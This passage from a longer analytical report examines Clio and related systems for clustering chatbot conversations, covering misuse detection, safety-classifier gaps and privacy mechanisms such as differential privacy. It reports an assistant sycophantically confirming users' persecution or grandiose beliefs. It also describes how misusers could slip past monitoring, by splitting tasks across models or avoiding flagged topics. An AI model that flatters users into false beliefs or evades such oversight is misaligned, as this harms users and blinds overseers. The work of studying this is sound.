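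Tamkin and colleagues also report a macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each category and then gives every category equal weight. For English, the score is 95.4%, the same as the accuracy, as expected when the categories are similar in size. If Clio had completely missed a 21st category of eight conversations, the score would have fallen to about 91%, while the accuracy would hardly have changed. A test with a few tiny categories would therefore be much more informative for a safety team, even if the categories were still supplied.

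Anthropic says in its paper that Clio is not useful for identifying very rare hazards, such as "a single example of extreme misuse".

Supplying the categories is the right approach for some purposes. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched Claude.ai conversations to almost 20,000 work tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The list was too long for Claude to read at once, so they used Clio's hierarchy step to arrange the tasks under 474 middle and 12 top categories. Claude then worked down from the top, choosing one branch at each level. The researchers knew the tasks in advance and wanted to measure how often each occurred, so a test with supplied categories is relevant to their work.

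### The test without supplied categories

Anthropic also ran Clio on both sets of invented conversations and let it create all the categories itself. The researchers compared Clio's categories with the original ones using confusion matrices, which are grids showing how many conversations from each original category ended up in each of Clio's. They judged by eye whether the new categories were sensible, and they gave no overall score.

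One good match was for the original category "requests for advice on academic cheating", which contained 763 conversations. Without seeing that category, Claude had created one named "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection", and Clio placed the largest group of the conversations there. The next largest group went to a category about unethical research and falsified results.

This is evidence of discovery, but under easy conditions. The 763 conversations were about 4% of the set, and Claude had written them as requests for advice on cheating. Anthropic also ran the concerning set separately from the ordinary one, so Clio had to pick out cheating as a category among topics such as drug manufacturing and extremism, but not among thousands of cover letters.

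Clio categorized geopolitics questions poorly, putting a significant fraction of them in "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues call this technically correct but suboptimal, because the category doesn't have a single subject. An analyst interested in geopolitics would have no reason to open it.

The test that produced the 94% included the same geopolitics questions, but there Claude could choose "questions about geopolitics" from a list. A category can therefore do well in one test and disappear into a vague heading in the other, even though both tests use the same conversations and the same method of forming base clusters.

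### Scoring categories that a system discovers

The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings of the same texts agree. For every pair of texts, it checks whether both groupings put the pair together or both keep it apart. It then corrects for chance, so that identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

For the six example requests, A to F, the correct groups are the scams (A, B and C), the editing requests (D and E) and the spying request (F). Suppose k-means is limited to two clusters. If it puts F with the scams, it agrees with the correct grouping on 12 of the 15 pairs, and the index is 0.59. If it leaves F alone and combines the scams with the editing requests, the index is 0.31. Normalised mutual information, another common measure, gives the two groupings 0.77 and 0.62. The grouping that hides the spying request does better on both measures, as it did on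 the k-means total. A high score on either measure therefore suggests that the common topics are grouped well, but a rare hazard could still be hidden in a larger cluster.

Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Calliope*, applied both measures to their own version of Clio, without supplying any categories. They used Gemini models instead of Claude and added keyword counts to the prompt for naming clusters. They ran it on public datasets, such as questions from bank customers and requests to voice assistants. They plot Clio's scores, but their written conclusions compare two Google systems: Calliope, which doesn't use embeddings, and Urania, a relative of Clio with formal privacy guarantees.

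In another test, a language model was given the descriptions of several clusters and had to identify which cluster a set of five summaries came from. This would be a good way to detect generic descriptions. If "Help with harmful requests" describes one cluster but fits three others equally well, the model can only guess.

Cohen and colleagues argue that clustering with a fixed embedding model is weak at finding topics that were absent from the model's training data. Such topics would include some new hazards, so this may be the most important criticism of Clio for a safety team. But their experiments don't settle the question, because the text collections they used cover familiar subjects such as banking, films and financial news.

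*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, June 2026) is a broader comparison that also leaves out Clio. It tests its own method against seven others on seven labelled collections. One of those methods, k-means on sentence embeddings, resembles Clio's first steps without the summaries. Kura, an open-source library inspired by Clio, would be a possible starting point for adding Clio to the comparison.

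An earlier test produced a score that looks much worse than Anthropic's. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified Clio because Anthropic's code was not public. They ran it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and its clusters averaged about 150 conversations. A language model rated how well each cluster's description summarised individual conversations in it, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The simplified Clio's average was below 1.4, and Urania's own descriptions scored slightly higher but also below 1.4.

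The low scores are consistent with the 99% that Anthropic reports for base cluster titles. Anthropic's reviewers judged whether a title fitted a cluster, whereas the language model judged whether a description written for 150 conversations was a good summary of one of them. "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics" would fit its cluster but be a poor summary of a single conversation. The low scores measure how little an analyst learns about any particular conversation from reading only the descriptions.

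## Clio: what it found when Anthropic searched for misuse

A description can point to a cluster worth investigating even if it tells an analyst little about any one conversation. Tamkin and colleagues report several occasions when Clio pointed Anthropic's safety staff to such clusters. These are case reports, so they can't be scored like the tests on invented conversations. Anthropic describes accounts that it removed, but it doesn't say how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, and nobody knows how much misuse the searches missed.

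### How a safety run differs from a research run

In a research run, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information. Anthropic skips both steps in safety runs, which search for misuse, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Safety runs sometimes include traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude, but the published cases all come from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai.

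Since these results reveal more about users, Anthropic restricts them to a small number of authorised staff. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team read conversations from it in a secure environment and decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone for being in a cluster. About 3% of conversations are put in the wrong cluster, so banning everyone in a cluster of 1,000 accounts would wrongly ban about 30 people, even if the cluster were accurately named.

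The research data that Anthropic shares with outsiders is a poor substitute for a safety run. Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the sample, before Shao and colleagues at Stanford received their clusters. Some results from the outside groups' runs still described violations. Anthropic shared most of these but redacted how users had got around its safeguards, so outsiders can learn what people attempted but not which new techniques worked.

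### Spam that broke no rule in any single conversation

In late September 2024, Clio identified a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Website owners use such keywords to make their pages appear higher in search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that an automated network was using the free version of Claude to produce spam, and removed the network for coordinated abuse.

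Suppose 400 accounts each ask for keywords about the same diet pill. To a reader, any one of these conversations looks like a small business trying to get more visitors, and a classifier that evaluates conversations one at a time has nothing to flag. The repetition is the evidence, and it becomes visible when the 400 requests are grouped into one cluster with a name, a size and a list of accounts.

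Clio compares the meaning of summaries, so it can group requests that share a purpose but few words. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of the networks they found used formats that a simpler search for repeated wording would have missed.

The cluster alone didn't prove coordination. K-means groups conversations by their embeddings, without using information about who wrote them, so requests from 400 unrelated shops for Christmas gift keywords might also form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues don't say what convinced the investigators, but the evidence had to come from the accounts. A research run would probably have shown the same cluster, because many accounts contributed to it, but nobody could have traced it to those accounts.

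The case also suited Clio unusually well. A spam network has to produce a lot of similar text to be worth running, and k-means is best at grouping text like that.

### Sexual role-play and resold access

A second large cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all using the same complex prompt structure. Anthropic prohibits explicit content, so a reader could have spotted a violation in a single conversation. But the company generally doesn't remove an account for one such violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated, which only a comparison between conversations could show.

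In the third case, heavy traffic from several accounts suggested policy violations, and staff found that the accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission. Clustering may have contributed less here, because a reseller's customers presumably ask about many topics, which would scatter their conversations over many clusters. A count of messages per account might have raised the same suspicion. The case still shows why safety runs keep clusters that come from only a few accounts.

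Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reports Anthropic as saying that Clio identified malicious uses that the company's "top-down" tools had missed. Those tools look for specified keywords or predicted kinds of misuse. The spam network supports the claim, since no rule about single conversations would have caught it. It is harder to tell how often Clio finds misuse that the other tools miss without a count of what each method found.

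### Watching computer use after its launch

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. The company had tested it for risks before release but expected to have missed some. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of them. The Trust and Safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues give no example of a cluster from this search, so readers can't tell whether it found a hazard that the earlier tests had missed.

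A second system that monitored the same launch is better documented. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how it works. Claude summarises each interaction, then reads a group of summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the activity. One report can cover hundreds of summaries. Claude is instructed to look for listed harms and to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. Each report cites interactions for a person to check.

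Their example of a harm that only adds up over many interactions is click fraud. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site, or from a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. You can't tell which from one request, but you probably could from a few hundred by the same user.

The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its list of harms didn't explicitly cover. This is discovery only in a limited sense, because a language model's training text includes plenty about bombs, so it can recognise the danger without a cluster of similar cases. Apart from known testers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues saw was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

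Clio and reports on individual users can each miss misuse that the other might detect. If a click farm spread its requests over a thousand accounts, each user's report would look harmless, but Clio could group the requests. One person buying ingredients for explosives probably wouldn't form a cluster in Clio, but could stand out in a report on that person. The user reports depend on the model recognising the harm, whereas a spam cluster can attract attention by its size even if the model doesn't recognise its contents as harmful.

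### The election and the yes-or-no question

Anthropic also used Clio in the months before the November 2024 US general election. It used Clio's yes-or-no filter, which Tamkin and colleagues call the screener, to narrow the sample to conversations that related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the 2024 election, "even if only loosely".

The phrase about loose relation makes the screener admit too many conversations rather than too few. That is sensible at this stage, because an irrelevant conversation does little damage and can end up in a harmless cluster, but the analysts never see a conversation that the screener rejects.

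Based on Anthropic's figures for the 2026 midterms, a perfect screener could raise the share of conversations with rule-breaking requests from about one in 50,000 overall to about one in 250 among those it selects.

Most of the clusters from 2024 that Tamkin and colleagues mention were benign, such as "Analyze and explain U.S. political system and processes". Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, read some conversations and remove accounts. Most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is legal but which the company's rules prohibit using Claude for.

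Tamkin and colleagues describe this as monitoring for "unknown unknowns", or risks nobody has thought of. The screener limits this monitoring to unknown risks within a known subject. Someone preparing fake social media accounts for an election might ask Claude for 50 short biographies of people in Ohio, without mentioning politics. The screener would probably answer "No", so the conversation would never be clustered.

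### Comparing safety classifiers with a concern score

Anthropic's safety classifiers flag conversations that may break its rules. To look for systematic mistakes by the classifiers, Anthropic randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late October and November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score on the following scale.

| Score | Meaning | Example in the prompt |
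|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not concerning | A chat about favourite books |
| 2 | Slightly concerning, probably harmless | A heated but civil political debate |
| 3 | Moderately concerning | A controversial topic that could escalate |
| 4 | Very concerning, probably needs review | Possible self-harm |
| 5 | Extremely concerning, needs immediate review | Explicit threats of violence |

For each cluster, Anthropic compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The Pearson correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect upward linear relationship. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so a linear fit on one measure explains about half of the variation in the other. Averaging within clusters evens out disagreements about single conversations, so the two methods may agree less on individual cases.

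The disagreements were more useful than the overall agreement. Some clusters had low concern scores but many flags, which suggested false alarms. These clusters included requests for help with résumés and job applications. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the personal details in a résumé resemble those in attempts to track or target someone. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which mention weapons, attacks and damage.

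Clusters with high concern scores but few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing conversations they should have flagged. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of a cluster named "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content" and only 31% of one named "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

The second figure doesn't mean the classifiers missed 69% of the violations in that cluster. Some of the role-play may have been within the rules, since cluster names tend to emphasise the worst conversations. Even where a classifier missed a violation, Claude may have refused the request, and Anthropic has other classifiers it left out of the comparison.

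Clustering helped here by showing a pattern in the errors. A developer could do little about one missed translation, which looks like a random error, but a cluster of them points to a particular weakness and provides examples for improving the classifier.

Anthropic treated the concern score as the correct answer because it had agreed well with human ratings. But comparing the score with the classifiers' flags can reveal missed harm only if the score reflects that harm. If Claude and the classifiers both fail to detect it, the cluster gets a low score and few flags, just as a harmless cluster would. This would probably have happened with the search-engine spam, since a request for keywords would score 1. Sorting clusters by concern would have put the spam near the bottom, so an analyst would have had a better chance of noticing it by its size or growth.

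### New hazards or new instances of old ones

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio revealed "novel forms of coordinated misuse attempts", such as automated spam from many accounts. The details may well have been new to Anthropic, but its rules already covered every case the paper describes.

| Find | Existing rule | What the search added |
|---|---|---|
| Search-engine spam | No coordinated abuse | The similarity between accounts |
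| Sexual role-play network | No explicit content or coordinated abuse | The shared prompt structure |
| Resold access | No unauthorised reselling | Suspicious traffic from a few accounts |
| Election campaigning | No political campaigning | The accounts doing it |
| Translated explicit text | No explicit content | A gap in the classifiers |

Although the harm was familiar, the translations come closest to a new kind of hazard because Anthropic hadn't known that the classifiers had a gap there.

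The published cases may understate what Clio can discover. Most of them end with Anthropic removing accounts, which requires a rule that the accounts broke. A hazard that no rule covered would more likely lead to a new rule or safeguard, as some results of the computer-use search may have done. Anthropic also has reasons not to publicize a new form of misuse before it can stop the misuse. Still, the safety cases in the 2024 paper contain no clear example of a hazard that nobody had named, though they are evidence that Clio finds unknown instances of known hazards.

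### Rare values that pointed to jailbreaks

Anthropic has since used the same approach to study Claude's own behaviour. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the assistant had expressed in each conversation, using short labels such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries".

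This produced 3,307 different labels. Huang and colleagues embedded the labels, clustered them with k-means and edited the resulting cluster names by hand. The hierarchy has 266 clusters at its lowest level, 26 at the next and five at the top: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. These clusters contain labels, whereas the clusters in Clio's safety runs contain conversations.

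Most of the common labels were unsurprising, such as "helpfulness" and "professionalism", which each appeared in about 23% of conversations. But the list also contained "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality". Most such labels appeared about 0.01% of the time, or in around 31 conversations if the percentage refers to the filtered sample. Huang and colleagues found that these cases shared particular tasks, and passed them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

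The question about Claude's values probably made these cases easier to find. A summary of the user's request might describe a jailbreak as "write a story about a captain and a prisoner", which would group it with thousands of other stories. But "dominance" is an unusual value for Claude to express, so labelling the assistant's behaviour can reveal misuse even when the request looks innocent.

A person could have found this without k-means or the hierarchy by reading through the list of 3,307 labels and looking for ones that Claude should never express. They could notice "amorality" even if it occurred in only 31 conversations, but would see nothing to worry about in the five broad headings at the top level. Huang and colleagues point out that the method is also open to bias, because Claude was judging Claude's replies and might be predisposed to find helpful behaviour. It could then give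 a harmful reply a respectable label.

### Harmful conversations that users liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might leave people less in control of their lives. They call this disempowerment and define three forms. A conversation might distort what a user believes about reality, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

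The study started with 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each form of disempowerment on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and described the behaviour it saw. Finally, k-means clustered these descriptions separately for each form and level.

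The most common severe form was potential for distorting reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. In some clusters, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. In both, it used emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED". In another group of clusters, users asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them word for word. In some of the conversations about such messages, users later expressed regret, saying "it wasn't me".

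When Sharma and colleagues had Claude label the cluster descriptions, the most common way of distorting reality was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and outright invention was rare. A safety team checking for false statements by the assistant would therefore miss many conversations in which the user supplied the false belief.

User complaints would be a poor way to find this hazard too. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

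Filtering before clustering allowed much finer clusters than an ordinary Clio run would give. For distorted reality, 7,200 moderate or severe conversations produced 132 cluster descriptions, an average of about 55 conversations each. To reach the same average without filtering, Clio would have to divide 1.5 million conversations into roughly 27,000 clusters. The disadvantage is that the researchers had to define the three forms before they started, so the clusters could reveal patterns within those forms but not an additional form.

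The cluster descriptions revealed a mistake in the classification. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find users who treated the assistant as an authority, for instance by calling it "Master". Claude had rated 539 conversations moderate or severe on this point, but in one of the most common patterns among them, users made the assistant call *them* "Master" and act as a servant. The total alone would not have shown this error. The researchers note that the pattern might be harmful in other ways, such as by inflating a user's sense of control.

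Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rating, but this is a loose test. On a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The first filter also kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered, and if the ones it dropped had something in common, no cluster would show it. Sharma and colleagues add that the cluster summaries were not always faithful to the conversations, and they present their results as a broad picture without precise rates.

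### What the threat reports say about clustering

Anthropic also publishes reports on serious misuse of Claude. In the best-known case from the August 2025 report, a criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them (Anthropic, 2025). Other cases involved North Korean workers who got remote jobs at US companies under false identities, and a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200.

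Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fake dating apps and surveillance of dissidents. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rewrite the malware until it went undetected. The report's "clusters" of criminal activity are sets of related operations that investigators have linked, not clusters produced by k-means.

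There isn't enough evidence to credit Clio with these cases. The August 2025 summary doesn't mention it, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page attributes detection in general to the company's tools (which may include Clio), its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Clio depends on many similar conversations, so it is unlikely to find an extortion campaign by one criminal. A report on that user's activity, like those for computer use, seems better suited to finding it.

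In the extortion case, Anthropic did use its discovery to build a classifier for this type of activity after banning the accounts. Its staff had to understand the operation before they could search directly for similar ones.

### The limits Anthropic states

Tamkin and colleagues call some of Clio's limits fundamental, meaning that better models or prompts would not remove them. These include its weakness with very rare behaviour and the difficulty of establishing intent. A user may lie about the purpose of a request, or divide a harmful project into harmless-looking parts and give them to different AI models. Anthropic would then have only some of the parts, and clustering them would not recover the rest. Clio's data is also limited to conversations with Claude, so it can't show whether someone used a phishing email or deleted it. Sharma and colleagues have the same difficulty distinguishing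 potential harm from actual harm, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

People may misuse Claude.ai differently from other companies' models, so a kind of misuse missing from Anthropic's clusters may be common elsewhere.

Finally, Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent, since any step in its analysis may miss it and the people responsible may have disguised it. Anthropic therefore treats clusters as leads to investigate further and also uses other methods.

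## Privacy rules that hide small groups: Clio's thresholds and Google's Urania

Anthropic applies Clio's minimum cluster sizes and privacy check in research runs but skips them in safety runs. The rules that protect five patients with the same rare illness also hide five people using the same new method of fraud.

### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Research runs have four layers of protection:

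1. Claude leaves private details out of each conversation's summary.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. Claude leaves private details out of each cluster's name and description.
4. Claude rereads the names and descriptions as a privacy auditor, and Clio removes clusters that fail.

The minimum cluster sizes do the most to hide rare hazards. Tamkin and colleagues don't give the numbers, but suppose a cluster needs at least ten accounts to be shown. Even if k-means put eight users' requests for help spying on a partner in their own cluster, no analyst would see that cluster.

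The auditor hides fewer hazards because it checks only whether a description identifies someone. Its instructions give the best privacy score to descriptions of suicidal thoughts and of non-consensual sexual role-play, but a description that names a small business fails. If 200 users wrote phishing emails to customers of one small bank, the cluster would pass only if Claude left the bank's name out of the description. Analysts might then not realise that the emails had a common target.

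### How much private information gets through

The auditor gives a text a score of 1 if it could identify an individual, 3 if it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 if it contains nothing specific. Scores of 1 and 2 count as failures. Anthropic ran the auditor on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages.

| Text | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | About 10% scored 1 or 2 |
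| Summaries | About 1.5% scored 1 or 2 |
| Cluster descriptions | Almost all scored 5, a few scored 4, none scored 3 or below |

The last result covers far fewer texts than the others. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, there were only 50 descriptions, and finding no failures among 50 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

The results also depend on the auditor. Anthropic tested it on 607 acceptable descriptions from real clusters and 630 descriptions to which Anthropic had added fictional private details, so the test covers the kinds of leak that its staff and models thought of. The auditor classified 98% of the 1,237 descriptions correctly. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio, and the auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters that revealed a patient's disease. Google's Urania resisted the attack better.

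### Why a minimum size is not a guarantee

Other companies also use minimum sizes. OpenAI publishes only results aggregated over 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues. But a minimum can still leak information. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company suppresses the count for high frustration, a reader can work out that one conversation showed it.

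Publishing a cluster can also reveal information. If a cluster must have at least ten accounts to be published, someone who already knows nine people who belong in it can infer from its publication that there is a tenth.

Liu and colleagues loosely compare Clio's protection to k-anonymity, a rule that each person in a published dataset must be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. They point out that Clio's exact guarantee is hard to state because it depends on how well a language model follows instructions such as "do not include any proper nouns", and a later model may follow them differently. Tamkin and colleagues accept that they can't easily offer a formal guarantee for a system that produces detailed written descriptions. Instead, they use several imperfect layers of protection and measure how much private information gets through.

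### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a published result. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes the aim as ensuring that no single conversation "overly influences the result".

Take two collections, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

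Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The extra conversation can make an output at most 1.11 times as likely with ε = 0.1, 2.7 times with ε = 1, and 148 times with ε = 5. The parameter δ is a small allowance for outputs that exceed this limit. If δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure ε-differential privacy.

A fixed minimum cluster size can't satisfy pure differential privacy. If the minimum is ten accounts, adding the tenth raises the probability that the cluster appears from zero to one, and no finite ε can bound that change. A differentially private system therefore adds random noise before it decides what to publish.

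The privacy losses from successive steps add up, so designers speak of a privacy budget. Processing a private result further adds no privacy loss, as long as it doesn't use the original data again.

### How Urania works

Urania, by Liu and colleagues, summarises and embeds conversations much as Clio does, using the same embedding model. It then spends its privacy budget on three operations.

Urania first clusters the conversations with a differentially private version of k-means. This releases only the cluster centres, because a list of which conversation belongs to which cluster would reveal private information. Urania then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre internally.

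Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. The noise can push an empty cluster over the threshold, in which case Urania gives it random keywords.

Urania uses the rest of its privacy budget to describe the clusters. For a sample of conversations from each cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords, without seeing any conversations or summaries. It therefore can't reveal any detail from a conversation that isn't in the keywords, even if it ignores every instruction about privacy.

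The drawback is that Urania can describe only what its keywords cover. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. Their simplified version of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a specific word such as "Russian" may not be on Urania's keyword list.

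A word for a new hazard is unlikely to be on Urania's list of keywords. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of making the list. In one, a language model suggests keywords for every conversation, and Urania keeps those whose count, after random noise is added, passes a threshold. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and five keywords per conversation, their formula sets the threshold at 55. A keyword that occurs in eight conversations would pass about three times in 100,000. Another method takes keywords from public conversations, which avoids the threshold but finds only words that already appear in them.

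### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their simplified Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M. They extracted topics from both sets of descriptions and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania recovered. The totals below include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics recovered | Clusters | Urania preferred |
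|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | About 3,700 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | About 3,300 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | Not given | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | About 300 | 64% |
| No noise | – | – | ∞ | 91% | Not given | Not given |

When Urania moved from its loosest privacy setting to the next loosest, it lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of the topics it had recovered. Liu and colleagues suspect that private clustering systematically drops some types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Small groups are the most likely to be dropped, because a few conversations have little influence on a cluster centre that has noise added to it.

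The last column shows how often a language model chose Urania's description of a conversation over the one from the simplified Clio. These choices are weak evidence of quality. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have favored broad descriptions because they seemed comprehensive, and that people might notice the missing detail more easily.

There is also little evidence that Urania protects privacy better in practice. Liu and colleagues ran both systems on sets of 100 invented conversations, included a sensitive medical conversation in half of 200 runs, and then tried to detect it from the published descriptions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. With this many runs, the standard error is about 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance. Urania's total ε in this test was 21, so its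 formal guarantee allows one conversation to change the probability of a given output by a factor of more than a billion.

Losing small groups matters less to someone studying popular uses. For example, Google used Urania to study broad trends in requests to Nano Banana, its image generator, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

### Filling in rare categories from general knowledge

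Urania builds its hierarchy from descriptions that are already private, so the upper levels use none of the budget. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, split categories from the top down instead, and return to the conversations at every level. A model proposes subcategories, and the system keeps those whose noisy count passes the threshold

τ = 1 + σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ),

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 10 and δ = one in a million, the threshold is about 49 conversations. If the same budget has to cover four attributes at three levels each, the threshold rises to about 180.

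Being able to find a rare group further down a hierarchy therefore reduces privacy. The eight spying requests may stand out among 200 conversations, but they are still far below either threshold.

To compensate, a second model adds categories that the data didn't support, using only its general knowledge, the surviving categories and a description of the dataset. It might well add "covert surveillance", which many texts discuss, but it is much less likely to propose a hazard that nobody has described. SHIP beat the strongest earlier private method at answering factual questions about WildChat by an average of 12.7 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues designed it for analysts who already have questions.

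### Five abusers under a strict guarantee

Suppose a system provides pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1 for each account, and five accounts use the same new method of fraud. Adding one of these accounts to the data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Each additional account can multiply it by at most the same factor, so the limit for k accounts is e^(kε). For all five accounts, the limit is e^0.5, or about 1.65.

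If random noise would produce a report of this fraud in 1% of runs without the five accounts, the report can appear in at most 1.65% of runs with them. A safety team that saw the report would learn almost nothing about whether the ring existed. The privacy rule also prevents any report that could appear only if the ring were in the data.

This limit applies to any five accounts, whatever their owners are doing, so better clustering or a better language model can't get around it. An exception for abusers would require the system to identify them first.

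The limit loosens quickly as groups grow. It is a factor of 148 for 50 accounts and too large to matter for a spam network of 400. A system can therefore have strong differential privacy and still find large-scale abuse, though it isn't guaranteed to.

Urania's privacy guarantee doesn't ensure that a ring of five accounts stays hidden. It covers a single conversation, while five accounts might have 100 between them. The lowest total ε that Liu and colleagues tested was 5. At that setting, the guarantee allows even five conversations to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^25, or about 72 billion.

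The ring would probably disappear even if private clustering isolated eight conversations about the fraud and their cluster passed the size threshold. At the strictest setting tested, the largest noise added to any of the 200 keyword counts would typically be about 25, so a keyword shared by all eight conversations could easily rank below irrelevant ones. At the loosest setting, the largest noise would typically be about 5, and the shared keyword would probably stand out if it was on the list of 200.

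### A separate version for the safety team

A company can avoid the conflict between privacy and safety by applying privacy rules to research and running a restricted version of the analysis without them for safety work, as Anthropic does. Differential privacy allows this too, because Urania's guarantee covers only the descriptions it releases, and the company still holds the conversations.

The two versions can work together. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the company reports misuse found in research runs to its Safeguards team. But a research run can alert the team to misuse only if the misuse is common enough to meet the minimum sizes.

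Users have to trust Anthropic more under this arrangement, because it tells them that the safety version exists but they can't check how the company uses it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants, and that someone could misuse such a system against civil liberties. A search for small groups with unusual requests could find five people organising a protest as easily as five people planning a fraud. In response to these concerns, Anthropic restricts access, keeps as little data as possible and describes the system publicly. It also consulted civil society groups, including about government access to the data.

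Outsiders can't examine the safety version either. The Imperial College London team had two weeks to look for privacy violations in the research clusters, and Anthropic's threat model for the published data excludes the company's internal use of the tool. Anthropic reports that staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters they reviewed for the three outside studies, not counting one facet that the company withheld entirely. Tamkin and colleagues give no comparable figures for safety runs, such as how many users' conversations staff opened or how many of those users had done nothing wrong.

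Anthropic could add noise to totals, such as the number of accounts whose conversations staff have opened, and publish them without exposing anyone. If the true number were 2,000, noise with ε = 0.1 would change it by only about ten on average.

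## TnT-LLM: Microsoft's method of writing the categories first

TnT-LLM writes its categories before it sorts any conversations. Unlike Clio and Urania, it never clusters embeddings, and uses them only at the end, as input to a classifier that learns the finished categories. Wan and colleagues tested it against a baseline that clusters embeddings with k-means.

Microsoft developed the method for Bing Copilot, the search chatbot formerly called Bing Chat. The name refers to its two phases, taxonomy generation and text classification.

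### Phase 1: drafting and revising the categories

Phase 1 starts with a sample of conversations and a written statement of what the taxonomy is for, such as labelling what users want. A model summarises each conversation in about 20 words with that purpose in mind. As in Clio, later steps can't use anything the summary omits. A cheap model is good enough, and Wan and colleagues suggest GPT-3.5-Turbo.

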